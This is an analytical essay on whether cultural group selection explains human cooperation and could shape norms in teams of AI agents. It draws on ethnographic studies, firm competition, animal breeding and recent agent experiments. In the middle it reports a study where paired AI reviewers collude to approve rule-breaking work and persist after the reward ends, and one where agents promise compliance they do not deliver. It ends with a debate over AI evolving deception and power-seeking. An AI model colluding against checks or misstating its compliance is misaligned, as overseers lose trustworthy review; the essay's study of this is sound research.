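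Comparing neighboring groups removes much of the influence of ecology, and the results are mixed. Brian Paciotti and colleagues studied a Tanzanian village where two ethnic groups, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe, live together. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers ever recorded in the ultimatum game, while the Pimbwe made low ones. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack. In Ecuador, John Patton found substantial differences between Quichua and Achuar people in one village. But in New Guinea, David Tracer found no significant difference between an Au village and a Gnau village only 1.5 km apart.

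### Herders in northern Kenya

High F makes cultural group selection possible but does not show that it happened. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested a more specific prediction. If selection has acted between culturally distinct groups, people's norms should favour cooperation within those groups, and people should be less willing to cooperate as cultural distance grows.

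Handley and Mathew worked with the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd livestock in dry country, compete for pasture and water, and sometimes raid each other. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, then calculated F, the share of variation that lies between groups. F was between 0.002 and 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within an ethnic group, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups. In a genetic study they cite of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the highest F was 0.002. When F is 0.002, a costly norm can spread only if its benefit is about 500 times its cost, whereas less than four times is enough when F is 0.215.

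Participants then judged 16 stories in which a character could help a stranger or refrain from harming one, for example by sharing a well or leaving the stranger's animals alone. The researchers varied whether the stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. As F between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperation fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

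The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. Cultural difference and geographical distance had a correlation of 0.93, so a statistical model has little information to separate their effects. Handley and Mathew respond that raiding norms were less correlated with distance, at 0.63, and still had the strongest effect. But every participant who judged a stranger from another ethnic group received the same average value of F, apart from some Rendille who judged a Samburu. Much of the contrast is therefore between people's own ethnic group and outsiders, and most theories of group loyalty predict that people will favour their own group. The stories were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to give anything up.

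The Rendille are an exception. They endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although other Rendille are culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on Samburu goodwill. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have deliberated about this norm. If so, a group can adopt a useful norm on purpose, without waiting for selection.

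Turkana norms also show that what benefits a group can harm outsiders. They encourage cattle raids on other ethnic groups but discourage raids among the nearly one million Turkana. In one Turkana area, raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Handley and Mathew argue that self-interest within each group should have produced norms of peace with neighbours too, since both sides would gain, and that only selection between groups explains why the norms against raiding stop at the ethnic boundary. This is plausible, but raiding could instead persist because peace requires both peoples to keep their word and neither can trust the other to do so.

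Beheim and Bell (2024) accept that the Kenyan findings agree with the standard model of costly cooperation, but add that F would mean something different if the groups mainly traded. People who need goods from another region, or help after a local drought, might develop norms of generosity towards outsiders even when the two cultures are very different. A high F therefore predicts favouritism only when the groups face the right kind of competition.

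### Could self-interest be enough?

Researchers agree that people help relatives, return favours and protect their reputations, but they disagree about whether these motives can explain cooperation on the scale of a tribe or a nation. Several of the 2016 commentaries argued that they can, and one claimed there was no evidence that cultural group selection plays any explanatory role.

In one version of the argument, human psychology evolved in small communities where people usually met again, so people in large societies mistakenly treat strangers as future partners. Handley and Mathew reply that people should then have been more cooperative towards those who live nearby, but they found no significant effect of distance. This is weak evidence against the idea, because distance and culture were closely correlated in their data. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*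 supports the role of repeated meetings, since it found that reciprocal cooperation among foragers depended on how stable their camps were.

Another possibility is that people behave well so that others will choose them as partners. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (2022) tested this against survey measures such as charity membership, trust in strangers and attitudes to bribery, and found that partner choice did not predict the differences between countries. This weakens one rival to cultural group selection, although the measures are again self-reported.

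Other critics argue that people design and maintain institutions for their own benefit, and that the group may benefit as a result. Village elders might enforce rules against theft because they own the most cattle. Such rules would look the same as rules produced by selection between groups. To tell which explanation was right, a researcher would have to find out whether the villages that adopted the rules came to replace or influence the others.

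Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, proposes that selection within groups made people cooperative. He argues that coalitions planned the killing of antisocial individuals, which carried little risk for the attackers because they outnumbered the victim. Over at least 12,000 generations, this favoured people who fitted in, without any need for competition between groups. His account explains a general readiness to follow norms better than it explains why norms differ between societies, so it and cultural group selection could both be true.

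Turkana warfare is the best case supporters of cultural group selection have against explaining human cooperation by reciprocity and reputation alone. Sarah Mathew and Boyd found that the average raiding party had 315 men, drawn from several parts of the territory and mostly not closely related. Many could not have known one another well enough to keep track of favours. Participation depends on a norm against cowardice, which men of the same age group enforce with beatings and fines. This shows that enforced norms can sustain cooperation on a large scale, but observing a single people cannot show whether raids between peoples selected that norm.

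### Competition between firms

Companies are easier to study than tribes because they compete openly and often fail. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) asked whether competition between firms makes workers more trusting. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful in dealing with people.

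In a sample of 614 American workers from 2004, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. The researchers measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that went to firms outside the largest 50. Their estimates imply that if this share rose from zero to 100%, the proportion of trusting workers would rise by 19 percentage points. Trusting people might prefer competitive industries, so the researchers also used a change that workers did not choose. From the mid-1970s, American states relaxed restrictions on banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and led to many new firms. Trust in a state stayed level for about three years after the change and then began to rise. The estimated effect was 1.6 percentage points a year. In German data that followed the same people over time, their trust rose when competition in their industry rose.

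*Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), a summary from the University of British Columbia, also describes an experiment the researchers ran in France. Players met a new anonymous partner in each round and received €10. Each could put money into a common pool, which grew by half and was divided equally, so a player got back €0.75 of every euro contributed. Without competition, contributions fell over the rounds, as they usually do. In the competitive version, a pair received its share of the pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another randomly chosen pair. Contributions were higher in every round and did not decline, and players afterwards expressed more trust in people generally.

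The payoffs help explain why. If everyone else contributes €5, a player in the ordinary game ends the round with €12.50 by also contributing €5, or €13.75 by contributing nothing. In the competitive game, a player who contributes nothing makes the pair lose to its rival and keeps only the original €10, so contributing is the better choice. But a player still gains nothing by contributing if nobody else does, so competition has turned a social dilemma into a coordination problem, as fines can.

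The experiment therefore shows that competition between groups can change behaviour without selection. No pair died out, multiplied or passed on its habits. The players responded to a new incentive, and people in a firm that might go bankrupt may do the same. The bank reforms provide better evidence that competition between firms raises trust, although easier credit could also have affected trust in other ways, such as by creating jobs. But Francois and colleagues tracked workers' trust rather than individual firms. To show selection, researchers would have to find that firms with cooperative norms survived or expanded more than the rest, and that new firms inherited those norms.

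### What depends on human psychology

Much of the human evidence involves minds that evolved to live under norms. Chudek and Henrich call this "norm-psychology" and argue that genes and culture shaped it together. Young children learn local rules with little prompting, insist that others follow them, and prefer to learn from people who share their accent. Many adults will pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again. Conformity, deference to prestige, loyalty to people who share a dialect and sympathy for the injured are all part of the same psychology. So is the tendency to fit in, which Wrangham argues was selected for over 12,000 generations.

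None of this necessarily applies to AI agents. Language models may have inherited some of these tendencies from human text, but researchers would have to establish that for each model. The measured values of F don't apply to agents either. The value of 0.215 between two Kenyan peoples depends on how people learn, marry and migrate, so it doesn't indicate how much teams of agents will differ.

Other findings depend only on how a population is arranged and how its members respond. If agents copy the local majority, groups can stay different even as they steadily exchange members, whether the agents are people or programs. If the fine for breaking a norm outweighs the burden of following it, agents that respond to payoffs will keep the norm, even if it is useless or harmful. If a group gets nothing unless it matches its rivals, cooperation within it can become self-enforcing. How long replacement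 takes depends on how often groups are compared and how strongly success affects their survival. The centuries in New Guinea reflect the pace of human wars and generations.

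## What groups of AI agents pass on

People learn the norms of their group over years, mostly from people who already follow them. An AI agent starts with whatever its operator gives it, and the operator can pass on some of what a team has accumulated and discard the rest. Premise 2, that groups of agents differ in their norms and pass them on, therefore depends on where the team's norms are stored.

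| Carrier | How faithful are copies? | Does it vary within a team? | Does it outlast a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact | Only if the team mixes models | Yes, until the vendor withdraws the model |
| System prompts | Exact, unless a model rewords them | Often, because specialists have their own | Yes, if the newcomer gets the old prompt |
| Each agent's memory | Exact as files, partial as a summary | Yes | Only if the operator hands it over |
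| Shared documents and tools | Exact, but agents may edit them | No | Yes |
| Division of roles | Depends on where the team records it | Always | Only if the newcomer takes the same role |

### Weights and prompts

A model's weights can be copied exactly, but identical agents can still behave differently because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a coding agent set up in 432 ways, with each version run five times on each of four scientific tasks. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in time on some runs but not on others. If a firm copies a team before its members have settled on a convention, the copy may well settle on a different one.

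A system prompt is easy to copy exactly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, each simulated user's assistant has two "genes", its model and its prompted attitude, and each gene has a 0.25% chance of changing at random. By Van Valen's measure, if teams lost a norm at that rate and those without it produced 10% fewer daughter teams, only about 2.5% of teams would lack it. However, the 0.25% is an assumption of the simulation, and it describes the text of the prompt, which may not reliably pass on the behaviour.

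Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this by moving the same text between models. They wrote a persona for an office assistant that always follows policy, added three short memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, and loaded these files onto three models from different developers. The agents then faced pressure to break policy in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Across 5,760 runs, only some changes of model clearly altered how often the agent complied. The files made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. Yet agents on all three models promised to comply when asked beforehand, so an operator could not have detected a change in compliance just by questioning the new agent.

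Tools may pass on some habits better than instructions do. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it did so, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. A team that inherits a tool for checking work may therefore be more likely to keep checking than one that inherits only an instruction to check.

### When a member leaves

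Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied what happens to an established practice when one of the agents involved leaves. Pairs of agents repeatedly checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and were rewarded for approving the work anyway. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had broken the rule in the same round twice. He saved the histories of 45 pairs at that point, 15 for each of three models, and continued them under different conditions. The whole study had 1,325 runs.

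Pairs that stayed together mostly kept colluding after the reward stopped. Even when Cahyono told them the reward had stopped, both agents broke the rule in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had received no reward never colluded.

He then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model. The reward had stopped, and the newcomers never adopted the practice in the next five rounds. The GPT-6-Luna agents that stayed still broke the rule in 73% of their decisions, compared with 56% for Gemini and 99% for DeepSeek. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, these rates were lower than with the old partner, so the newcomers influenced the agents that stayed more than the other way around.

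With the reward still running, collusion came back. The table gives the number of runs in which it had formed again within five rounds.

| Model | One veteran, one newcomer | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Keeping a veteran made collusion return faster in two of the three models. DeepSeek pairs colluded so readily that a veteran could hardly speed them up. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer and the veteran ran on different models.

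The agents' memories sustained the collusion. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories, collusion ended in every history. He also tried deleting only one part of the memory, such as past messages or private reflections. Across three models and three such deletions, collusion ended in only one of the nine combinations, when GPT-6-Luna agents lost their past messages.

### Inheritance or relearning?

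Newcomers ignored the practice when it brought no reward, and when it did, they had the same reason to adopt it as any fresh agent. The faster return therefore may not show a group passing its norm to a new member. The figures for GPT-6-Luna suggest that the veteran's own habit explains more than half of the rise in collusion when a veteran replaces one of two newcomers. In pairs of newcomers, each agent broke the rule 31% of the time, so if they acted independently, both would break it in about 10% of rounds. Pairing such a newcomer with a veteran that breaks the rule 75% of the time would raise this to about 23%, even if the newcomer learned nothing from the veteran. The observed rates of collusion were 12% for two newcomers and 33% for a veteran and a newcomer.

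GPT-6-Luna newcomers broke the rule somewhat more often when paired with a veteran, in 40% of their decisions, but the difference was not consistent across histories. DeepSeek newcomers broke it 79% of the time with either kind of partner. The evidence that newcomers learned from veterans is clear only for Gemini, whose newcomers broke the rule 49% of the time with a veteran and 22% of the time otherwise.

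It is also doubtful whether the practice was still a norm after the reward stopped, since the veterans kept it up even when their partners refused to join in. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono limited agents' memory to their last five rounds. Collusion faded as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory and had disappeared by the sixth round, while pairs with full memories still colluded in 72% of rounds over the same period. The agents seem to have colluded because they remembered the reward, and the more recent rounds of mutual rule-breaking were not enough to sustain the practice.

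In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because shared expectations, incentives and imitation can all produce the same cooperation. They had groups of four agents play a public goods game, and after each round every agent privately reported what it thought members typically contributed and what they ought to contribute. Researchers could put the same questions to a newcomer before it had earned anything, to see whether it had picked up the group's expectations. However, the questions can influence the result. Muralidharan and colleagues fed the answers back into the agents' prompts, which raised contributions with all four models they tested.

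A more decisive experiment would use two equally rewarded practices. Several teams of ten would start out saying M and several saying Q, and the operator would replace one agent at a time until no founders remained. If every team still used its original letter, a common incentive could not explain why the teams differed. The naming game gives some reason to expect this result, since its agents nearly always switched to their partner's letter after a failure, and a newcomer here would meet nine teammates using the same letter. Cahyono's newcomers met only one veteran and gained nothing by matching it. His results are therefore stronger evidence against the inheritance of disadvantageous or pointless practices than against the inheritance of conventions.

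How an operator replaces agents also affects what the group passes on. If the operator replaces ten agents one at a time, the other nine can teach each newcomer. But replacing all ten at once means the new team can inherit only what the operator copied or what the old team wrote down.

### Norms in writing

In the simulations in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents share a stock of fish that regrows but can collapse if they take too much. They get no formula linking their actions to their earnings. In each round, every agent proposes a short rule in its own words and the group votes. The program then sends the exact text of the winning rule to every agent to guide how much they harvest and whom they punish in the next round.

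Agents can also learn from successful peers, but the vote kept groups going longer. In tests with three models and a limit of 50 rounds, groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither mechanism, 18 with only learning from peers and 27 with only the vote.

The program sends every member the same wording of the rule, so a newcomer could read it on arrival without having to infer it from anyone's behaviour. But no agents joined during the simulations, and Gupta and colleagues leave turnover to future work. Having a written text also doesn't guarantee that the rule will last, since members can vote for a different one in any round.

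*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world in which agents search for food, reproduce and die after at most 100 time steps. They can leave short texts on the ground, which other agents can read, edit, carry off or destroy. In the main version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, more than 16 times the longest possible life. Agents wrote joint plans, decrees, a collaboration wiki and notes about food. One guide assigned work by personality, with exploration going to adventurous agents and safety to cautious ones.

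Many texts built on earlier ones. The researchers had Claude models read the logs and trace which texts had influenced which, and the longest chains of influence averaged 175 links. In a variant where agents could write texts but not see existing ones, communities showed the least collective memory and the least division of labour. The agents could still talk to one another, so the difference suggests that writing helps groups retain how they organise themselves.

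The evidence on norms is less clear. The models that analysed the logs identified cultural norms most often in the variant without visible texts. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms spread through conversation but did not last. That is plausible, but a count of norms doesn't show how long any of them lasted.

A lasting text doesn't guarantee a lasting norm either. Late in one run, a text ordered all agents to report to a command hub. About a hundred steps later, another declared such mandates outdated, and within a further hundred steps a third threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. Even so, text can be passed on more faithfully than personality, the other thing agents inherit in this world, because a text stays the same until somebody edits it. A new agent receives its parent's personality, but each trait has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount, typically 0.3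 on a scale from −1 to 1. After 16 generations without selection, these changes would add up to about 0.85 if the scale had no limits, enough to erase most of a founder's character.

### Roles

An operator can't reproduce a division of roles by copying one agent, because agents in different roles have to differ. Suppose a firm has one agent that negotiates and another that checks the contracts. If the firm fills every role with copies of its best negotiator, it loses that arrangement. To preserve it, the firm has to copy the whole team and give each copy the prompt and notes for its role.

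When a single member leaves, its colleagues may help preserve its role by treating the newcomer as they treated its predecessor. In Cahyono's experiment, each newcomer took over its predecessor's name. GPT-6-Luna veterans broke the rule in 73% of their decisions whether or not Cahyono told them about the replacement, and none mentioned the replacement when giving reasons. But the newcomers didn't behave like their predecessors, so colleagues' habits alone may not be enough to preserve a role. A newcomer could learn what the others expect by reading a role guide like the one in *TerraLingua*.

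### What makes teams alike

Selection between teams requires differences between them, and firms limit these differences by building agents on the same few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, groups of agents using models from the same developer tended to reach similar levels of agreement about norms. Changing the model affected the level of agreement much more than starting the agents with altruistic or selfish beliefs.

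Firms don't fully control when their models change, either. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced on its *Model deprecations* page that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Every team that used the old model through Anthropic's own service had 60 days to switch, even if its norms were working well.

Moving an agent to a new model version can change its judgments more than rewriting its prompt or software does. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked different versions of the same models to review the same scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of them worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% worth accepting. Changing the prompt or the software around the model shifted a given version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points. Across these changes,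 the gap between old and new versions of Claude and Gemini stayed between 43 and 79 points.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a second set of 57 papers. An update might likewise make every team stricter while leaving some stricter than others. But when a norm is all or nothing, such as whether agents hold a price, a large enough shift makes all teams behave the same way.

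Some changes in a model's behaviour are hard to notice because its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Vendors can switch such a name to a new version. The behaviour of a fixed version can also change, because the vendor controls the system that runs it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed version's answers in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one had not changed.

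Updates, like migration, make teams more alike. Migration moves variation from between groups to within them, but a complete update can remove it altogether. If a firm has 200 teams, half made up entirely of agents that hold their prices and half of agents that don't, then F, the between-group share of variation, is 1. If the firm moves half the agents in every team to a new model that never holds prices, the share of price-holders drops to 50% in the first half of the teams and stays at zero in the rest, so F falls to a third. Once the firm has moved the remaining agents, none hold prices. F is then undefined because no variation remains within or between teams, and selection cannot act until new differences arise.

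Copying prompts can act like migration if each team takes one agent's prompt from a common library, but it erases the differences between teams at once if they all adopt the most successful team's prompts. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) examines the effect of learning from outsiders in a model of human groups deciding how to use AI. In the model, a way of using AI that benefits the group but harms the individual can spread only if people learn much more from their own group than from others.

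Moving agents between discussion groups can also produce uniformity. In one version of the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, 12 agents discussed their contributions in groups that the program reshuffled at random every round. Their estimates of a typical contribution, on a scale from 0 to 10, had a standard deviation of 0.85 at first and 0.10 by the end. All the agents came to share one standard, whereas three closed groups might each have developed their own.

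### What keeps teams different

Few of the seven mechanisms that help human cultures stay distinct carry over automatically to AI teams. Conventions do, because a newcomer does best by adopting the local one. Flint and colleagues' analysis implies that a team that keeps its memories can also remain different from new teams running the same model.

Updating the model puts this protection at risk even if the operator saves every file. In the naming game, overturning a convention took a committed majority with Llama 2 but only about one agent in 48 with Llama 3. A team that moved from the older model to the newer one might keep its convention at first, but a single committed agent could then be enough to change it. The format of the notes also matters. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories stored in fixed fields transferred reliably to a new model, while with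 condensed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the move.

Private documents also protect differences by keeping one team's customs out of other teams' prompts. In *TerraLingua*, an average of 41% of the agents in a community read a given text written there, compared with 6% of outsiders. Part of this gap comes from the method, because agents could read texts only where they found them, and the researchers identified communities partly by who met and who exchanged texts. But rival firms have stronger reasons than these agents to keep their notes private, so differences are more likely to last between firms than between teams at one firm that pools what its agents learn.

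### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured F for teams of agents in actual use. The calculation itself is feasible. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) describes a simulation that divides selection on behaviour into a group part and an individual part at every time step. Wiedmann and colleagues separated variation between configurations from variation between repeated runs, but each configuration was a single agent, so their figures don't measure differences between teams.

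A firm with many teams could estimate F from its own logs by recording how often each agent follows a norm, such as passing on difficult clients. F alone would not establish premise 2, because teams can differ through luck or because they serve different clients. The firm would also need to copy each team several times, give all the copies similar work and prevent contact between them. If copies of the same team resembled one another more than they resembled copies of other teams, the teams would have passed something on. The firm could then repeat the test, copying only the prompts, only the memories or only the shared documents, to find out which of them carried it.

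## Who selects AI agents, and whether they select groups

Premise 4 is that someone or something keeps and copies some teams of agents and drops others. Without this, a norm can't spread by selection, even if teams differ in their norms and pass them on faithfully. Animal breeders have deliberately selected whole groups, and their experiments are the best evidence that the method works.

### Choosing cages instead of hens

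In the 1970s, Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many small populations and selected among the populations by size. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014), a review of breeding for traits that depend on an animal's companions, reports that populations became larger when Wade selected for large ones and smaller when he selected for small ones. Selecting individual beetles did not work, and in one case populations shrank although the aim was to enlarge them. Wade had put the groups together at random, so he could select only on chance differences between them.

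William Muir applied the idea to hens on egg farms. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, so farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 Muir began breeding a line of White Leghorns with intact beaks. He housed the daughters of each cock together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole, according to how well its hens survived and laid. The table gives the results from *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996).

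| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by about 30%. By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone, 9.1% of which died in the year. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

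Muir kept the unselected hens alone, so these figures don't rule out that conditions in the shared cages also improved over the years. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a later trial that does rule this out, because it put three kinds of hen into the same 12-bird cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, against 54% of hens from the unselected line.

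The third kind was a commercial strain from the same original stock, and 89% of those hens died. For about 20 years, its breeder had chosen birds by how well they and their relatives laid in single cages. The commercial hens were the best layers of the three when caged alone, but when housed together they did worse than the group-selected hens on every measure of egg numbers. Their breeder had never measured what a hen did to her neighbours, and commercial farms hide the problem by trimming beaks and dimming the lights.

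### Why the best layers made bad neighbours

Suppose a hen bullies her eight cage mates away from the feed, so that she lays 10 more eggs than average and each of them lays 3 fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens will choose her. But the cage as a whole loses 14 eggs (10 − 8 × 3), so a breeder who compares cages will reject her family. If bullying spreads to every hen, each gains 10 eggs from her own bullying and loses 24 because of her cage mates' bullying.

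Ellen and colleagues write a hen's total inherited effect on output in her cage as d + (n − 1)s, where d is her effect on her own output, s is her effect on each cage mate and n is the number of hens in the cage. When cage mates are unrelated, choosing the best individuals selects for d, and s changes only if it is linked to d, which is sometimes harmful. For one crossbred stock, in which hens that lived longer tended to shorten the lives of others, they predict that a generation of individual selection would cut average survival by 8.1 days. Selecting whole cages of unrelated hens would raise it by 10.5 days, and selecting cages of full sisters would raise it by 24.1. For a purebred stock without this conflict, they predict almost equal gains from the two methods with unrelated hens, at 9.7 and 9.6 days.

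The same test applies to AI agents. Ranking them one by one damages a team only if the habits that raise an agent's own score lower its teammates' scores. An agent that answers quickly and leaves errors for others to fix would do this, like the bullying hen. An agent that writes clear notes because it needs them itself would also help its teammates, so it would be favoured whether agents were ranked individually or as teams.

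In a companion paper to Muir's, Craig and Muir (1996) compared how the three kinds of hen behaved. Young adults of all three stocks behaved alike when each bird lived alone. In cages of 12, they differed in six of the 12 recorded categories of behaviour, with the group-selected hens fighting least and the commercial hens most. But group-selected cocks were more aggressive than unselected ones when the researchers matched them in pairs. Selection had changed how hens treated one another in shared cages, the only setting that affected a family's results, without making the birds gentler in general.

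### Groups made from outside

Caged hens form a group because a breeder built the cage. The microbiologist Paul Rainey thinks natural surroundings can also divide organisms into groups. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an imaginary pond in which bacteria can get enough oxygen only at the surface, where they need a reed to cling to. Each reed carries a separate mat of bacteria that grew from a single cell. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat settles on the vacant reed and starts a new one. The mats vary, die and leave offspring that resemble them, although no bacterium has evolved a way to form groups, because the spacing of the reeds keeps the mats separate. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding.

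His colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell built a scaffold in the laboratory. They mixed equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which looked yellow together, and put the mixture into 60 wells on a plastic plate. The two kinds were genetically identical except for the fluorescent protein that gave them their colour. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 wells and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. In one version, they chose the 30 at random. Green cells grew slightly faster, and after 35 rounds every well was green. When they instead chose the wells closest to yellow, the mixture survived.

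Selection between wells thus held back a change that selection within wells was driving, even though red and green cells didn't affect one another in any special way and each new well resembled its parent only as closely as the sample allowed. In a sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed well, the number of red cells typically differs from 50 by about five. The experiment is evidence that an outsider can make selection act on groups, but it isn't evidence about norms, since a well's colour is only a matter of proportions.

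Rainey expects such selection to improve inheritance as well. Suppose only one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent, and a mutation raises this to half. If each community that resembles its parent founds ten more, then after two rounds an ordinary community will have one such descendant and a mutant will have 25. In a model by Guilhem Doulcier and colleagues, communities evolved interactions that corrected the proportions of their members, and they continued to resemble their parents after the scaffold was gone. Similarly, if a firm keeps copying its best teams of AI agents, those that write down their customs clearly should leave more successors that share them, so selection could favour good handover notes as well as the customs they describe.

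Rainey doubts that human groups could become units of this kind. A state would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to change groups or have children outside their own, split the groups that met some target, and let them replace the rest. He calls such rules draconian and can't see who would sustain them. For software, they are ordinary administration, because an operator already decides which agents work together, whether they can change teams, and which teams to duplicate or shut down.

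### Is AI bred or wild?

Most of the argument about selection on AI has concerned a different danger, that it will produce selfish agents. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since developers keep and copy the features of successful systems. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubted that these circumstances would hold for advanced AI. He expected competition to push companies and governments to adopt whatever agents worked best, and he expected those agents to be deceptive and hungry for power.

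In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. A dog breeder's kennel meets the conditions too, and many breeds have become meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicting the results with a narrow definition that covers only blind selection without a selector.

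Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, because an army could breed AI systems for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting. Safety depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich expect breeders in a market to want safety, as airlines did. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

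The example also shows a limit of their argument. Passengers avoid airlines that crash because passengers die in the crashes. If a team of agents profits at the expense of people who are neither its owner nor its customers, nobody choosing between teams has the same reason to drop it.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the debate with *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn mainly about the second. Even very simple digital organisms that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time have evolved parasites and cheats that nobody wanted. Boudry equates this distinction with his own between domesticated and feral AI,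 so the two sides disagree more about how near blind selection is than about what it does.

### The objections and Boudry's answers

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think domestication is a misleading comparison. Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control than before. That is true, but a chess program deals only with positions on a board. An agent that can use a computer and understand its instructions has many more ways to evade them, whether or not it wants to.

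They also object that nobody controls the selection. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify it, and each selects for something different. To them, this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan, often without realising it, and dogs now range from poodles to fighting breeds because breeders wanted different things. Many independent selectors should therefore make it less likely that all AI systems develop the same dangerous trait.

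Boudry's reply works only if the selectors want different things. Dog owners want different traits in a dog, but a thousand firms that sell advertising would largely agree on wanting higher earnings. If each firm copies the teams of agents that earn the most, the firms will all select for the same thing without coordinating, and a norm that raises earnings at every firm will tend to spread to all of them.

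Selection also continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may breed its model for docility, while platforms that use the model select for whatever keeps people watching or gets past a filter. Boudry accepts this but compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In his view, the harm is real but comes from what humans want, so calling the product selfish explains nothing. The comparison is more useful for assigning blame than for predicting what will happen. Tobacco companies knew what they were designing, whereas an operator who copies profitable teams of agents may not know why they are profitable.

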